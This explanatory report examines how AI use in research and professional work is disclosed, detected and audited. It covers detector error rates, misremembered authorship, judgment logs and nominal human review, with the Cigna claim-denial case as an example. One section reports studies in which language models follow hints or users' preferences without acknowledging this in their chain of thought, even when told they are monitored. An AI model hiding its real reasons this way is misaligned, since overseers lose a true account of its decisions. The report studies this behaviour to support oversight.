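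Editing appears in 96.5% of ICLR disclosures, and creating synthetic data in 2.1%. The 109 computer scientists surveyed by Mohapatra and Pruthi rated disclosure as most necessary for synthetic data, theoretical models and new hypotheses, and as rarely necessary for editing. Authors may use AI more for editing, or they may find editing easier to admit. In economics, by contrast, about four in five of the disclosures that Fourie could classify mention coding, data work, literature searches or analysis.

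### How researchers estimate undisclosed use

To estimate undisclosed AI use, researchers need a measure that does not depend on what authors say. One method is to count words across a whole literature. Cokyasar tracked 31 words that language models tend to overuse, such as "intricate" and "pivotal", in the abstracts of engineering articles. By 2025 they appeared 55.4 times per 10,000 words, compared with the 27.0 expected from the earlier trend. "Underscore" appeared 24 times as often as expected, while four other formal words, taken together, became less common. A related method used by He and Bu produced an estimate that, in early 2025, about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

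These methods estimate AI use across groups of papers and cannot identify which individual papers used it. The words that suggest AI use also change. Use of "additionally" fell by 28% between the first and second halves of 2025, perhaps because the models changed or because authors learned to delete it.

An AI detector, by contrast, estimates from the wording whether a particular text came from a model. NeurIPS (2026), another machine-learning conference, describes one called Pangram, which splits a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI text, and flags those above 0.75. The document's score is the percentage of windows flagged. A score of 100% therefore means that every window contains signs of AI, not that AI wrote every word.

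Researchers run AI-text detectors on papers and compare the results with what authors disclosed. Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on manuscripts submitted to ten cancer journals and flagged 23% of the abstracts from 2024 (*Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*). *Nature* reported that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, although the publisher required it (quoted in Price 2025, *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*). Wolfrath and colleagues flagged 195 articles at *JAMA Network Open*, only six of which disclosed AI help with the writing.

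### How often is a flag right?

Detectors can miss AI text (a false negative) or flag human text (a false positive). *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) treats the rates of these two mistakes as the main measures of a detector's quality. Even with a low false positive rate, many flags can be wrong if few of the texts are AI-written.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. Here is what it would do with 1,000 texts:

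| | If 20% are AI-written | If 2% are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written texts | 200 | 20 |
| Correct flags (90% of these) | 180 | 18 |
| Human-written texts | 800 | 980 |
| False alarms (1% of these) | 8 | 9.8 |
| Share of flags that are right | 180 ÷ 188 = 96% | 18 ÷ 27.8 = 65% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. If *p* is the share of texts that are AI-written, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate, then the share of flags that are right is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

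Researchers can also estimate the share of texts that are AI-written, *p*, from the share flagged, *q*, using *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*). Wolfrath and colleagues flagged 2.7% of the articles in *JAMA Network Open*. With the same error rates as in the table, about 1.9% would contain AI text, and about 71 of the 195 flags would be false alarms. The six disclosures would then come from about 124 articles instead of 195, raising the disclosure rate from 3% to 5%. The conclusion that few people disclose would still hold, but an editor who accused all 195 sets of authors would be wrong about more than a third of them.

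The detectors' real error rates are uncertain. Evanko and Di Natale tested their detector on 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT came out, and it flagged 40, or 0.22%. *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (Jessica, 2026) cites a false alarm rate of roughly 1 in 10,000 from Pangram's own audits. Wolfrath and colleagues used a different detector, Originality.AI, which flagged up to 2.2% of articles per month before AI writing tools were popular.

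Missed AI text is harder to measure. The detector flagged only six of the 15 *JAMA Network Open* articles that disclosed AI writing help. If it catches just 40% of AI-assisted articles, their estimated share in the journal rises from 1.9% to about 4.3%. Fifteen articles are too few to establish that rate, and some authors may have used AI very lightly.

People who want to hide AI use can also reword the output. A LessWrong post, *one pager brief on pangram labs*, reproduces detection results for reworded text. GPTZero's detection rate fell from 96% to 35%, while the rate for a version of Pangram trained on such text fell only from 100% to 94%.

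Specialists disagree about what detectors are good enough for. The University of Florida (2026) reports that a team including its researcher Traynor found commercial detectors "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts". In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth objects that four Pangram employees co-wrote the newspaper study, which relied on Pangram, and this is a fair reason for caution about the 9.1%. Russell and colleagues also ran a second detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 of their articles. It agreed with Pangram on 98% of the articles Pangram had called human, but on only 78% of those Pangram had called AI-generated. Yet even if a fifth of the 200 flagged articles they read were false alarms, seven disclosures among the remaining 160 would still be very few.

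Errors in detecting AI text do more harm when an institution uses the results to punish individuals than when a researcher uses them to estimate a total. NeurIPS required everyone submitting a position paper to state how they had used AI and to attest that it had done no more than copy-edit the text. The organisers checked all 969 submissions with Pangram and rejected 178 outright. They cite a false alarm rate below 0.1%. The harder task is telling AI writing, which was not allowed, from heavy copy-editing, which might be, and the organisers tested this on passages from only ten papers.

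### Why a detector cannot find AI reasoning

An AI detector receives only the finished text. If two people submit the same words, one having worked out the argument alone and the other having taken it from a model, both get the same score, and a more accurate detector wouldn't change this. The epidemiologist in the earlier example, who got a hypothesis and an analysis from a model but wrote the paper unaided, would normally pass. A researcher who reasoned alone and had a model translate the result might not. Evanko and Di Natale say their detector could not distinguish text that AI had translated or edited from text that AI had written from scratch.

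Detectors can also miss small amounts of AI-written text. In the NeurIPS tests, Pangram never flagged a passage in which AI had written 20% or less, yet that share could easily include the passage's conclusion.

Disclosures of AI use and flags for AI-like prose rarely overlap in Fourie's economics papers. About one in seven papers that disclosed AI use was flagged, and about one in eight flagged papers disclosed AI use. If *D* papers disclosed AI use, then about *D*/7 were also flagged, which means about 8*D*/7 were flagged in total. The number of papers with a disclosure, a flag or both is therefore about *D* + 8*D*/7 − *D*/7 = 2*D*. Counting flags as well as disclosures would roughly double the estimate of AI use, but would still miss anyone who used AI only for data work and didn't disclose it.

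Fourie used a strict detector. In *How do we know if writing is AI?*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) used the AI detector Pangram and flagged at least one passage in almost half of the economics papers on arXiv, an online repository, and in about a quarter of those from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

### Why people stay silent

Some people who don't disclose AI use aren't trying to hide it. He and Bu suggest that many authors don't know the rules or can't tell how much AI use requires disclosure. People also forget minor uses, and they can be mistaken about whether an idea came from them or from the model. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers, some of whom had decided for themselves that their AI use was appropriate or thought it was too normal to mention.

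Others have good reason to expect that disclosure will hurt them. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments for *The transparency dilemma* (2025), involving roles such as professor, job applicant, analyst and designer. In each, participants trusted people who disclosed AI use less than those who did not. Students, for example, trusted a professor less after learning that AI had helped with the grading. Trust still fell when the disclosure was worded more softly, and when participants were told it was compulsory. It fell less among participants who liked technology. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to people seeing AI-assisted work as less legitimate, a departure from how the job is supposed to be done.

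In another experiment, as Mirończuk describes it, Niszczota and Conway asked 402 Americans in 2023 about a researcher who delegated part of a project to either a language model or a PhD student. When the researcher used the model, participants thought the delegation was less morally acceptable, trusted the researcher less with future projects and expected less accurate results. They weren't told whether anyone had checked the output, so a disclosure that describes the checks might do less damage, although the experiment didn't test this. The participants were also members of the public, and editors might react differently.

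Disclosure can increase trust. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a 2026 study of research summaries in which readers speculated about who had written a text if it came without a disclosure. A disclosure ended the speculation and made readers trust the text more. Readers rated summaries described as written by a person and edited by AI highest for clarity, and those described as entirely AI-written lowest for quality and trust. This gives authors a strong reason to describe whatever AI did as editing.

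Schilke and Reimann also found that people are trusted less when someone else exposes their AI use than when they disclose it themselves. The incentive to disclose therefore depends on the chance of being caught. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, a person who cares only about trust will disclose when that chance is above one half and keep quiet when it is below. Detectors raise the chance for people who paste in AI text but not for people who borrow an argument and rewrite it, so the pressure to disclose is weakest where AI supplied the reasoning.

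Fang and colleagues describe the "AI ghostwriter effect", a 2024 finding by Fiona Draxler and colleagues that writers acknowledge help from AI less often than the same kind of help from a person. This may not be dishonest, because many people think of a model as a tool, like a spellchecker, whereas a human ghostwriter can feel cheated and complain. But a contribution log that leaves out tools will exaggerate what its human authors did.

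### Chat logs as evidence

A disclosure can also tell an opponent in a lawsuit which records to ask for. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product rule protected documents a defendant had created with Claude. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive charged with fraud, had used Claude to work through possible defences and then passed the results to his lawyers. The government later seized the documents. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to give user data to the authorities, and that the defence lawyers had not told Heppner to use Claude. Sending the documents to them afterwards did not make the documents privileged.

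Other judges have protected AI exchanges from disclosure. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge in California treated prompts written by a party's lawyers as work product. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a judge in Michigan ruled that a woman representing herself did not have to hand over her exchanges with ChatGPT. The protection seems to depend on who used the tool, for what purpose and under what terms, and the law is far from settled.

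All three cases concern people preparing for litigation. Prompts written by the police analyst or a company's safety team would usually have no such protection. If the prompts were relevant to a lawsuit, the other side could ask for them, including any half-formed ideas they contained. A prompt such as "Give me reasons to ban these fans" would look bad in court even if the analyst had also asked for reasons to admit them.

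The studies of disclosure don't measure how many people keep quiet for this reason. The risk is greater for process logs than for brief disclosures, and some organisations may respond by keeping fewer logs. But an organisation that deletes relevant records once it expects a lawsuit can face sanctions, and one that never kept any can't use them to show that its staff checked the model's answer. Organisations would reduce the risk and still have logs if they set a fixed retention period and had staff use only work accounts covered by a confidentiality agreement.

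### What raises disclosure

Publishing an AI policy does little by itself. He and Bu found that signs of AI writing increased about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. About two thirds of the disclosures they found came from journals with policies, which made up about the same share of the journals studied. He and Bu did not know when each journal adopted its policy, so some policies may have been too new to have had an effect.

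Asking about AI use in a specific place and about specific tasks looks more promising. Elsevier's separate declaration is the best evidence for using a specific place, although Elsevier's authors may differ from other publishers' in ways that Cokyasar did not measure. The DAISY form, which takes authors through a list of activities, supports asking about specific tasks.

Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a disclosure template that conferences could include in the files authors use to format their papers. Authors would have to say whether they used AI for each task that survey respondents rated most in need of disclosure, such as proposing hypotheses. They would also describe how they checked the output and take responsibility for it. A template could easily produce more statements like the one in those 95 submissions, but this one at least has blanks that authors must fill in, so hiding AI's role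 in proposing hypotheses would require an explicit lie rather than a vague omission.

Institutions can also make it easier for writers to be honest. An author who discloses that AI translated a paper may reveal to reviewers that English is not their first language, so Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding disclosures of language help until the review is over. Fang and colleagues suggest reminding writers of the AI uses that writers themselves think call for disclosure, such as pasting in large amounts of AI text. Neither idea has been properly tested.

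The opposite approach is to punish false answers. NeurIPS normally rejected position papers without appeal if they had a Pangram score of at least 90%. It lowered the threshold to 50% for authors who had declared no AI use or declared nothing, and rejected 22 papers on that basis. The lower threshold gave authors a reason not to deny AI use, but the conference also banned AI from writing the papers, so an author who had broken that rule had to either admit it or lie. A rule that permits AI use and punishes only false statements about it would give authors more reason to tell the truth.

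NeurIPS let authors defend another 123 papers with their own records. They had to supply a version history showing the paper before AI worked on it, just after its largest AI edits, and as submitted, with an analysis showing that AI had added no new substance. Authors who had kept drafts could do this in an afternoon, but those who hadn't would struggle even if they had followed the rules. Unlike a disclosure form alone, this requirement gives people a selfish reason to keep a process log.

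## Can human and AI reasoning be told apart?

Even a version history as full as the one NeurIPS asked for may not show whose thinking is in a paper. An author could save and disclose every draft, prompt and answer, but if the central idea developed over forty messages with a model, a reader may still be unable to tell whose idea it was.

*Nobody Did This* (Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem contribution dissolution, a condition in which "the social basis for attribution, originality, and accountability has been blurred". In ordinary teamwork, colleagues see who proposes a framing, who objects, and how the proposer defends it. The paper calls this "witnessed contribution" and distinguishes it from provenance, which covers only what somebody produced and how. When a colleague arrives with an idea they developed with a model, the others can't tell whether that person could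 defend it, and the person may not know how much of the idea is their own.

In one of their cases, a team member has an AI agent clean up meeting notes before sharing them, and the agent reorganises the argument in a way that shifts credit for the main ideas. In another, an agent merges two colleagues' positions into a single text. The authors accept that documentation works when the contributions stay separate, as with a grammar check. Otherwise they see a "documentation trap", because disclosures, watermarks and logs all rely on the assumption that evidence of who contributed what exists and only needs collecting.

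The organisers of an October 2026 workshop planned an exercise to show how hard it can be to tell human and AI contributions apart, even with detailed records. Groups would receive a finished report, its drafts and a log of every AI interaction. They would then try to determine who had the idea for the central framing, whose position won when two colleagues disagreed, which contributions survived the AI's rewriting, and who should answer for the central claim if it was wrong. The organisers predicted that groups would find no definitive answers in the log. But the organisers planned to create the materials themselves, so the exercise illustrates their argument without testing it. Keeping the meeting notes as they were before the AI cleaned them up would also partly solve the problem in some cases. A log can't settle who should answer for a claim, because that depends on what the team or its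 employer agreed.

Their claim that the evidence sometimes never existed is harder to dismiss. Christoph Riedl, one of the authors, told Northeastern Global News, for *Who gets credit when AI joins the team?*, that an exchange with a chatbot often runs over several days and draws on the chatbot's stored memories, so a prompt captures only a small part of it. The paper's acknowledgments show how hard it is to separate human from AI contributions. The authors say they made all thematic decisions without AI and used Claude and Grammarly to refine the language and streamline the structure, but by their own argument, changing a text's structure can change what it argues.

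### People misremember whose idea it was

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested how well people remember what AI contributed. They gave 184 people eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and asked for five ideas on each, in a few keywords. Participants then wrote a sentence about every idea. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw their sentences again, mixed with some they had never seen. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had used AI for the idea and whether they had used it for the sentence.

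| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When participants had written up an idea from the chatbot, they did worse than guessing, which would be right half the time, because they usually claimed the idea as their own. They saw only the sentence during the test, and many said they had judged by its style, so their own wording probably misled them. The epidemiologist who wrote up a model's hypothesis would be in the same position when filling in a disclosure form.

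Asking people how sure they are wouldn't help much, because participants were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong about the source of these ideas. Their average confidence was 80 out of 100.

Forty quick ideas about somebody else's problems are easier to forget than a hypothesis a scientist has worked on for months. But authors often fill in disclosures much later than a week after the work, and after many more exchanges. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* describes how hard it becomes to recognise one's own wording when AI edits between rounds of revision. Its author typically revises a manuscript about 20 times, and recalls that a senior researcher's edits once had a similar effect. But a senior researcher may remember their suggestions or keep notes, as Zindulka and colleagues point out about human collaborators in general.

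People also tend to take credit for successes and blame something else for failures. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who used ChatGPT freely scored 0.42 on an index of this bias, while those who used it with a reflection step scored 0.21. Forms that make authors reflect may therefore reduce the bias but are unlikely to remove it.

Imteyaz and colleagues cite the memory experiment, but it supports only part of their argument. The researchers' software had recorded where every idea came from, so they could mark each answer right or wrong. The contributions were perfectly separable even though people's memories of them failed. In a statement from the University of Bayreuth, Zindulka concludes that it is unrealistic to expect students to disclose details of their AI use from memory, and that documenting the process from the outset works better.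 The experiment is a strong argument for process logs over later disclosures.

### AI can shape the goal as well as the text

Process logs work less well when a model influences what somebody decides to ask for. Kim and colleagues tried to measure this influence in their logged conversations. They had a model judge whether each earlier action was directly connected, implicitly connected or unconnected to a requirement, such as a rest stop after lunch on a day in Manhattan.

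Models did almost all of the work of carrying out the goals, but influenced the goals themselves mostly in the details. In technical tasks they supplied constraints, assumptions and correctness checks that users rarely specified, and in data analysis they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did. Such details can determine a result. In the invented safety test, for instance, a drafting model might suggest counting a false statement as deception only if the user acts on it. An analyst who agreed would find fewer cases, and might sincerely believe they had set the criteria themselves.

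The model's share also depends heavily on how people use it. Kim and colleagues ran simulations in which AI played both the user and the assistant. When the simulated user could leave instructions vague, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70%. In a separate comparison, making the assistant send a message before each action raised its share from 24.5% to 42.9%. An institution that wants its staff to set the criteria could ask them to write the criteria into their first prompt, then check the log to see whether they had.

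Even a good analysis of a log doesn't settle how much credit somebody deserves. Two graduate students, acting as teaching assistants, used Kim and colleagues' tool to review the same students' conversations with AI. They saw broadly similar patterns of AI use, but one gave a student's work 0 and the other left it at 100. With only two graders, this is weak evidence of how common such large disagreements are.

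The change of nearly two points on a five-point scale also needs careful interpretation, because it concerned users' views of how much of the work they had carried out themselves. Users revised their ratings of the AI's part in shaping the goals in both directions. Those ratings changed by an average of 1.6 points, up or down, but the net fall was only 0.4, so users did not generally underrate the AI's influence on goals. Kim and colleagues add that the scores on the screen may have influenced some users.

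### Seeing an answer changes what people think

A model can influence a judgment without contributing a word to the text. In a 2026 study in *Science Advances*, people wrote about social issues with an AI assistant that suggested biased ways to complete their sentences. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, the study included two experiments with 2,582 participants, whose attitudes in a later survey had moved towards the AI's position. Scientific American reports that this happened even to people who used none of the suggested text. Comparing the suggestions with those people's essays would not reveal the AI's influence. Participants mostly did not notice the change, and warning them about the bias didn't prevent it.

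AI suggestions can also make separate judgments less independent. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), groups of five people labeled quotations, some with suggestions from GPT-4. People who saw the suggestions chose labels closer to the model's. All five were significantly more likely to agree when the suggested labels were already highlighted on the screen. A record that all five agreed would be accurate, but it would be weaker evidence than agreement among five people who had judged independently.

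However, people often keep their own answer when an AI disagrees with them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI system's answer and could then change their own. They switched in 32.7% of the trials in which the AI disagreed with them, and in 0.3% of those in which it agreed. When a final decision matches the AI's, the person may have been persuaded or may have already agreed, and a log of the final decision alone can't show which.

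Suggestions can influence models too. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026) gave models a score for the research paper they were reviewing and found that it could affect both their own scores and the reasons in their reviews. If the police analyst writes "I think these fans are dangerous" in the prompt, the model's agreement is not much of an independent opinion. The log would include the prompt, so anyone reading it could see the analyst's suggestion.

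### What a chain of thought leaves out

Many models write intermediate reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A process log can include this text, but the text may omit what determined the answer.

To test whether a model's chain of thought reports what influenced its answer, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert prefers answer C. If the model changes its answer to C, they check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test with 12 open-weight models (which anyone can download) and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

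The rates depend partly on who or what decides what counts as an acknowledgment. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In a keyword search, Young also found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers, so an institution that saved only the answers would lose most of the acknowledgments.

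Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, studied something closer to office work. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the model received signs of the user's political views. These were either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history. They arrived either in the user's message or through a tool the model appeared to have called. The researchers then measured how often the answer followed the user's preference although the chain of thought did not mention any decision to do so:

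silent following = (share of answers that follow the preference) × (1 − share of those whose chain of thought records the decision)

Answers followed the preference about half the time. If a model recorded the decision in 40% of those cases, it would follow the preference without recording the decision in 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6). All 15 open-weight models recorded the decision less often when the preference came through a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably make them record it more often.

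Suppose the analyst's AI assistant finds an email in which the analyst tells a colleague they expect trouble. The assistant might rate the risk as high because of that message but cite only past incidents in its explanation. Its chain of thought might not mention the message either, but a list of the files it opened would include it. Somebody could then repeat the request several times with and without the message and compare the ratings. Saving the inputs is therefore more important than saving the model's account of its reasoning. The chain of thought is still worth keeping, since even an incomplete one can expose a problem, but if it omits a reason, that is only weak evidence that the reason had no effect.

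### Why a percentage can mislead

A manager may want a single number for how much of the work was human. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 60% of the flaws in a set of reports, an AI system working alone catches 50%, and together they catch 80%. The reviewer's share of those 80 points depends on who comes first in the calculation:

| Order | Reviewer | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer counted first | 60 | 20 | 80 |
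| AI counted first | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Average of the two (Shapley value) | 45 | 35 | 80 |

The Shapley value comes from game theory. It is the average of what a contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could join. For contributor *i* in a group *N*, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *S* is any set of the other contributors, including the empty set, and *v*(*S*) is what that set achieves alone. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly that set comes before *i*, and the second is what *i* adds to the set. With two contributors, each order has a weight of one half.

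*Explaining the "Why"* (2026) lists the properties that make this the only fair additive division. The shares add up to the total, a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing, and two contributors who always add the same amount get equal shares. If the total is the sum of two scores, each contributor's share of the total is the sum of their shares of those scores.

These are good reasons to use the Shapley value to divide a bonus. But it can't show who caught the flaws, because 30 of the points (60 + 50 − 80) are for flaws that both would have caught, and the average gives each of them 15. One could therefore truthfully say that the reviewer contributed 75%, 56% or 37.5% of the result.

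The reviewer's share can also change even if their work stays the same. If the company buys a better AI system that catches 75% alone, and the pair now catch 90%, the reviewer's Shapley value falls to (60 + 15) / 2 = 37.5 points, or 42% of the total. *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021) points out that Shapley values give only an average measure of each contribution. The share therefore doesn't show who found a particular flaw, even if the AI found the one that would have caused a disaster.

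The numbers for the calculation are also hard to get. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the formula to three AI agents that answer medical questions together, which requires a score for each of seven possible teams. Ten contributors would require 1,023 scores. Researchers can run AI agents in every combination, but a reviewer who has read the AI's list of flaws can't review the same report again as if they hadn't. The log of a joint review contains only the joint result, so the reviewer's score for working alone has to come from other reports.

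### Writing down a judgment first

A record can be useful without dividing up the reasoning, if it states facts that somebody can check. One of the most useful is what a person had seen when they wrote down a judgment. The police analyst's record might look like this:

| Time | Entry | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| 09:40 | Analyst has read the incident files and writes "medium risk", with reasons and 60% confidence | The analyst's view before seeing the model's answer |
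| 09:45 | Model receives the same files, without the analyst's view, and answers "high risk", citing disorder at an earlier match | The analyst's rating did not sway the model |
| 10:15 | Analyst checks the earlier match with the host force and changes the rating to "high risk" | What changed after the model's answer, and what the analyst checked |

If the analyst had read the model's answer first, the final rating might have been the same, but nobody could have known whether the model had changed it. Experimenters measure how much advice changes people's judgments using the same sequence of judgment, advice and final decision, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls the judge-advisor system.

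Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose a version for accountants. The accountant records an estimate, the evidence for it and a level of confidence before seeing any AI output. The AI then links the claims in its answer to sources, and the accountant checks them and explains in the conclusion which advice they accepted or rejected. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a related workflow for social scientists, in which people make decisions about a study before they can see the resulting estimates. In the infection study, this would have prevented the epidemiologist from choosing a method for its result.

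The best direct evidence that judging before seeing AI advice helps comes from a study of trainee teachers. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave them classroom scenarios and asked for a teaching plan and a reason for it. One scenario described a pupil who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading AI recommendation treated the pupil's silence as a lack of engagement. Some participants recorded their own answer before seeing the recommendation, and others saw it first.

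When the advice was misleading, those who judged first had 1.9 times the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason. For example, if 40% of the other group had been right, about 56% of this group would have been. When the advice was good, they did slightly worse. That difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment could not rule out a real loss. Yan's participants came from one Chinese university, and a panel of experts decided which answers were right.

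A slight loss would make sense, because people get attached to what they have written. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten sets of decisions, including medical diagnoses and judgments about fake videos. When people disagreed with an AI that was right, they accepted its advice only 34% of the time. The paper therefore proposes that a person and an AI judge each case separately, and that a second person, also without AI advice, decides when they disagree.

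Across the ten pooled sets, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It also produces a clear record, because at least one person has always reached the final answer without seeing the AI's. However, the researchers calculated these results by combining existing judgments and did not observe teams using the method. When the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary AI advice. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

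The second opinions take time, because disagreements required a second person in 22 to 49% of cases. At that rate, 1,000 cases would take 1,220 to 1,490 human judgments. The method also works only where a person can do the task alone, which rules out searching 133 million transcripts. An office could limit the extra work by having staff judge before seeing the AI's answer in only a random tenth of its cases. If their final decisions agreed with the AI much less often in those cases than in the rest, seeing the AI's answer first was probably influencing them.

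Huang and colleagues have not tested whether their procedure improves judgments. They warn that it could take up scarce time, make an accountant more attached to an early mistake or become a formality. Staff in a hurry could write "medium risk" every time, without examining the case, just to unlock the AI's answer. The early entry shows only that the person had not yet seen the answer in that system. They may have asked another chatbot at home, or an AI may have chosen which files they read.

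Judging first is also little help to the author whose idea grew over forty messages, unless the author wrote something down before the first one. For such cases, Ye suggests "judgment ownership checkpoints", decisions that a named person must be able to explain, defend and, if necessary, correct. In peer review, these could include the assessment of a paper's novelty and the final recommendation. An editor who doubted an objection could then question the reviewer to find out whether they understood it, even if nobody could tell who had thought of it.

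## Does a recorded approval show that a person judged?

An editor can question a reviewer they doubt, but most institutions rely on a signature. The Tenth Circuit's certificate, California's AI-assisted police reports and audit files all require a named person's approval. That approval doesn't show whether the person examined the work. Approval without real examination is called nominal review.

Even conscientious people can drift into approving without judging. Suppose a caseworker has to approve 120 computer-scored benefit claims in a seven-hour day, which leaves three and a half minutes for each. Reading the medical evidence takes fifteen minutes per claim, so reading it for every claim would take 30 hours. If the software is right 97% of the time, a caseworker who approves everything will be right about 116 times a day and may never hear about the four mistakes.

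Rare errors are also easier to miss. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If reviewers of AI output behave similarly, they will catch a smaller share of a more accurate tool's errors, though fewer errors will remain overall.

The reviewer may then take the blame for an error they had little chance of catching. Ye cites Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for cases where responsibility falls on the nearest person even if they had little control.

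### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, refused claims. A system called PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) checked each test or treatment against the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it. It sent mismatches to medical directors, doctors the company employs to review claims. Former employees said that the directors signed the refusals in batches without opening patients' files, and one recalled that a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

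The health insurer Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, saying it was not "medically necessary". A medical director had signed the refusal letter, which suggested that a doctor had considered the case. Internal records showed that the same director had refused about 60,000 claims in one month. An independent reviewer later found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

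Those records included a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each director had cleared. According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna kept the scorecards to track its directors' output, but they also served as a crude process log that showed how little time the doctors had spent on the denials they signed.

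The average time per claim limits how many claims could have received a longer review, though it doesn't show how long any particular claim took. At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. Taking two minutes on 1% of the claims would use up all 100 hours, so at least 99% must have received less than two minutes.

Cigna had a financial reason to avoid reviewing claims individually. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a refusal in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had simply paid many smaller claims. In 2014 it estimated that adding one nerve test to the PxDx list would let it refuse some 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Individual review at the usual cost would have eliminated that saving.

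Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions in a lawsuit over PxDx. The company says directors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", and in a statement quoted by Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, it says AI does not power PxDx. A list of permitted combinations is much simpler than a language model, but people can approve the output of either without examining it. A better defence is that a doctor needs only seconds to confirm that two codes don't match, but that check isn't enough, because van Terheyden's test was necessary despite the mismatch.

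Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the terms of their insurance plans entitling them to payment. But the patients also said that their plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. Drozd rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm. His order doesn't establish that the patients' allegations are true, because he had to assume they were at that stage of the case.

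Cigna's records also helped its defense. One of its medical officers stated that every PxDx refusal produces a particular letter and that three of the six patients had no such letter. The patients suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx but had no evidence, and the three without letters lost their claims about the review process. A process log can expose nominal review only if someone outside the institution can see it.

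The case is still some way from a verdict. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In it, the two sides asked the court for until March 2027 to argue whether the patients may sue on behalf of everyone affected. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

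### Do careful reviewers catch the errors?

Reviewers who do look at the evidence still miss many of an AI system's mistakes. Three medical experiments measured this by giving doctors advice that the researchers knew to be wrong:

| Experiment | Reviewers | Accuracy in the comparison condition | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, 2023 | 27 radiologists reading mammograms | With correct advice: 80% for the least experienced, 82% for the most | 20% for the least experienced, 46% for the most |
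| Jabbour and colleagues, 2023 | 457 American clinicians diagnosing breathing failure | Without AI: 73% | About 62% |
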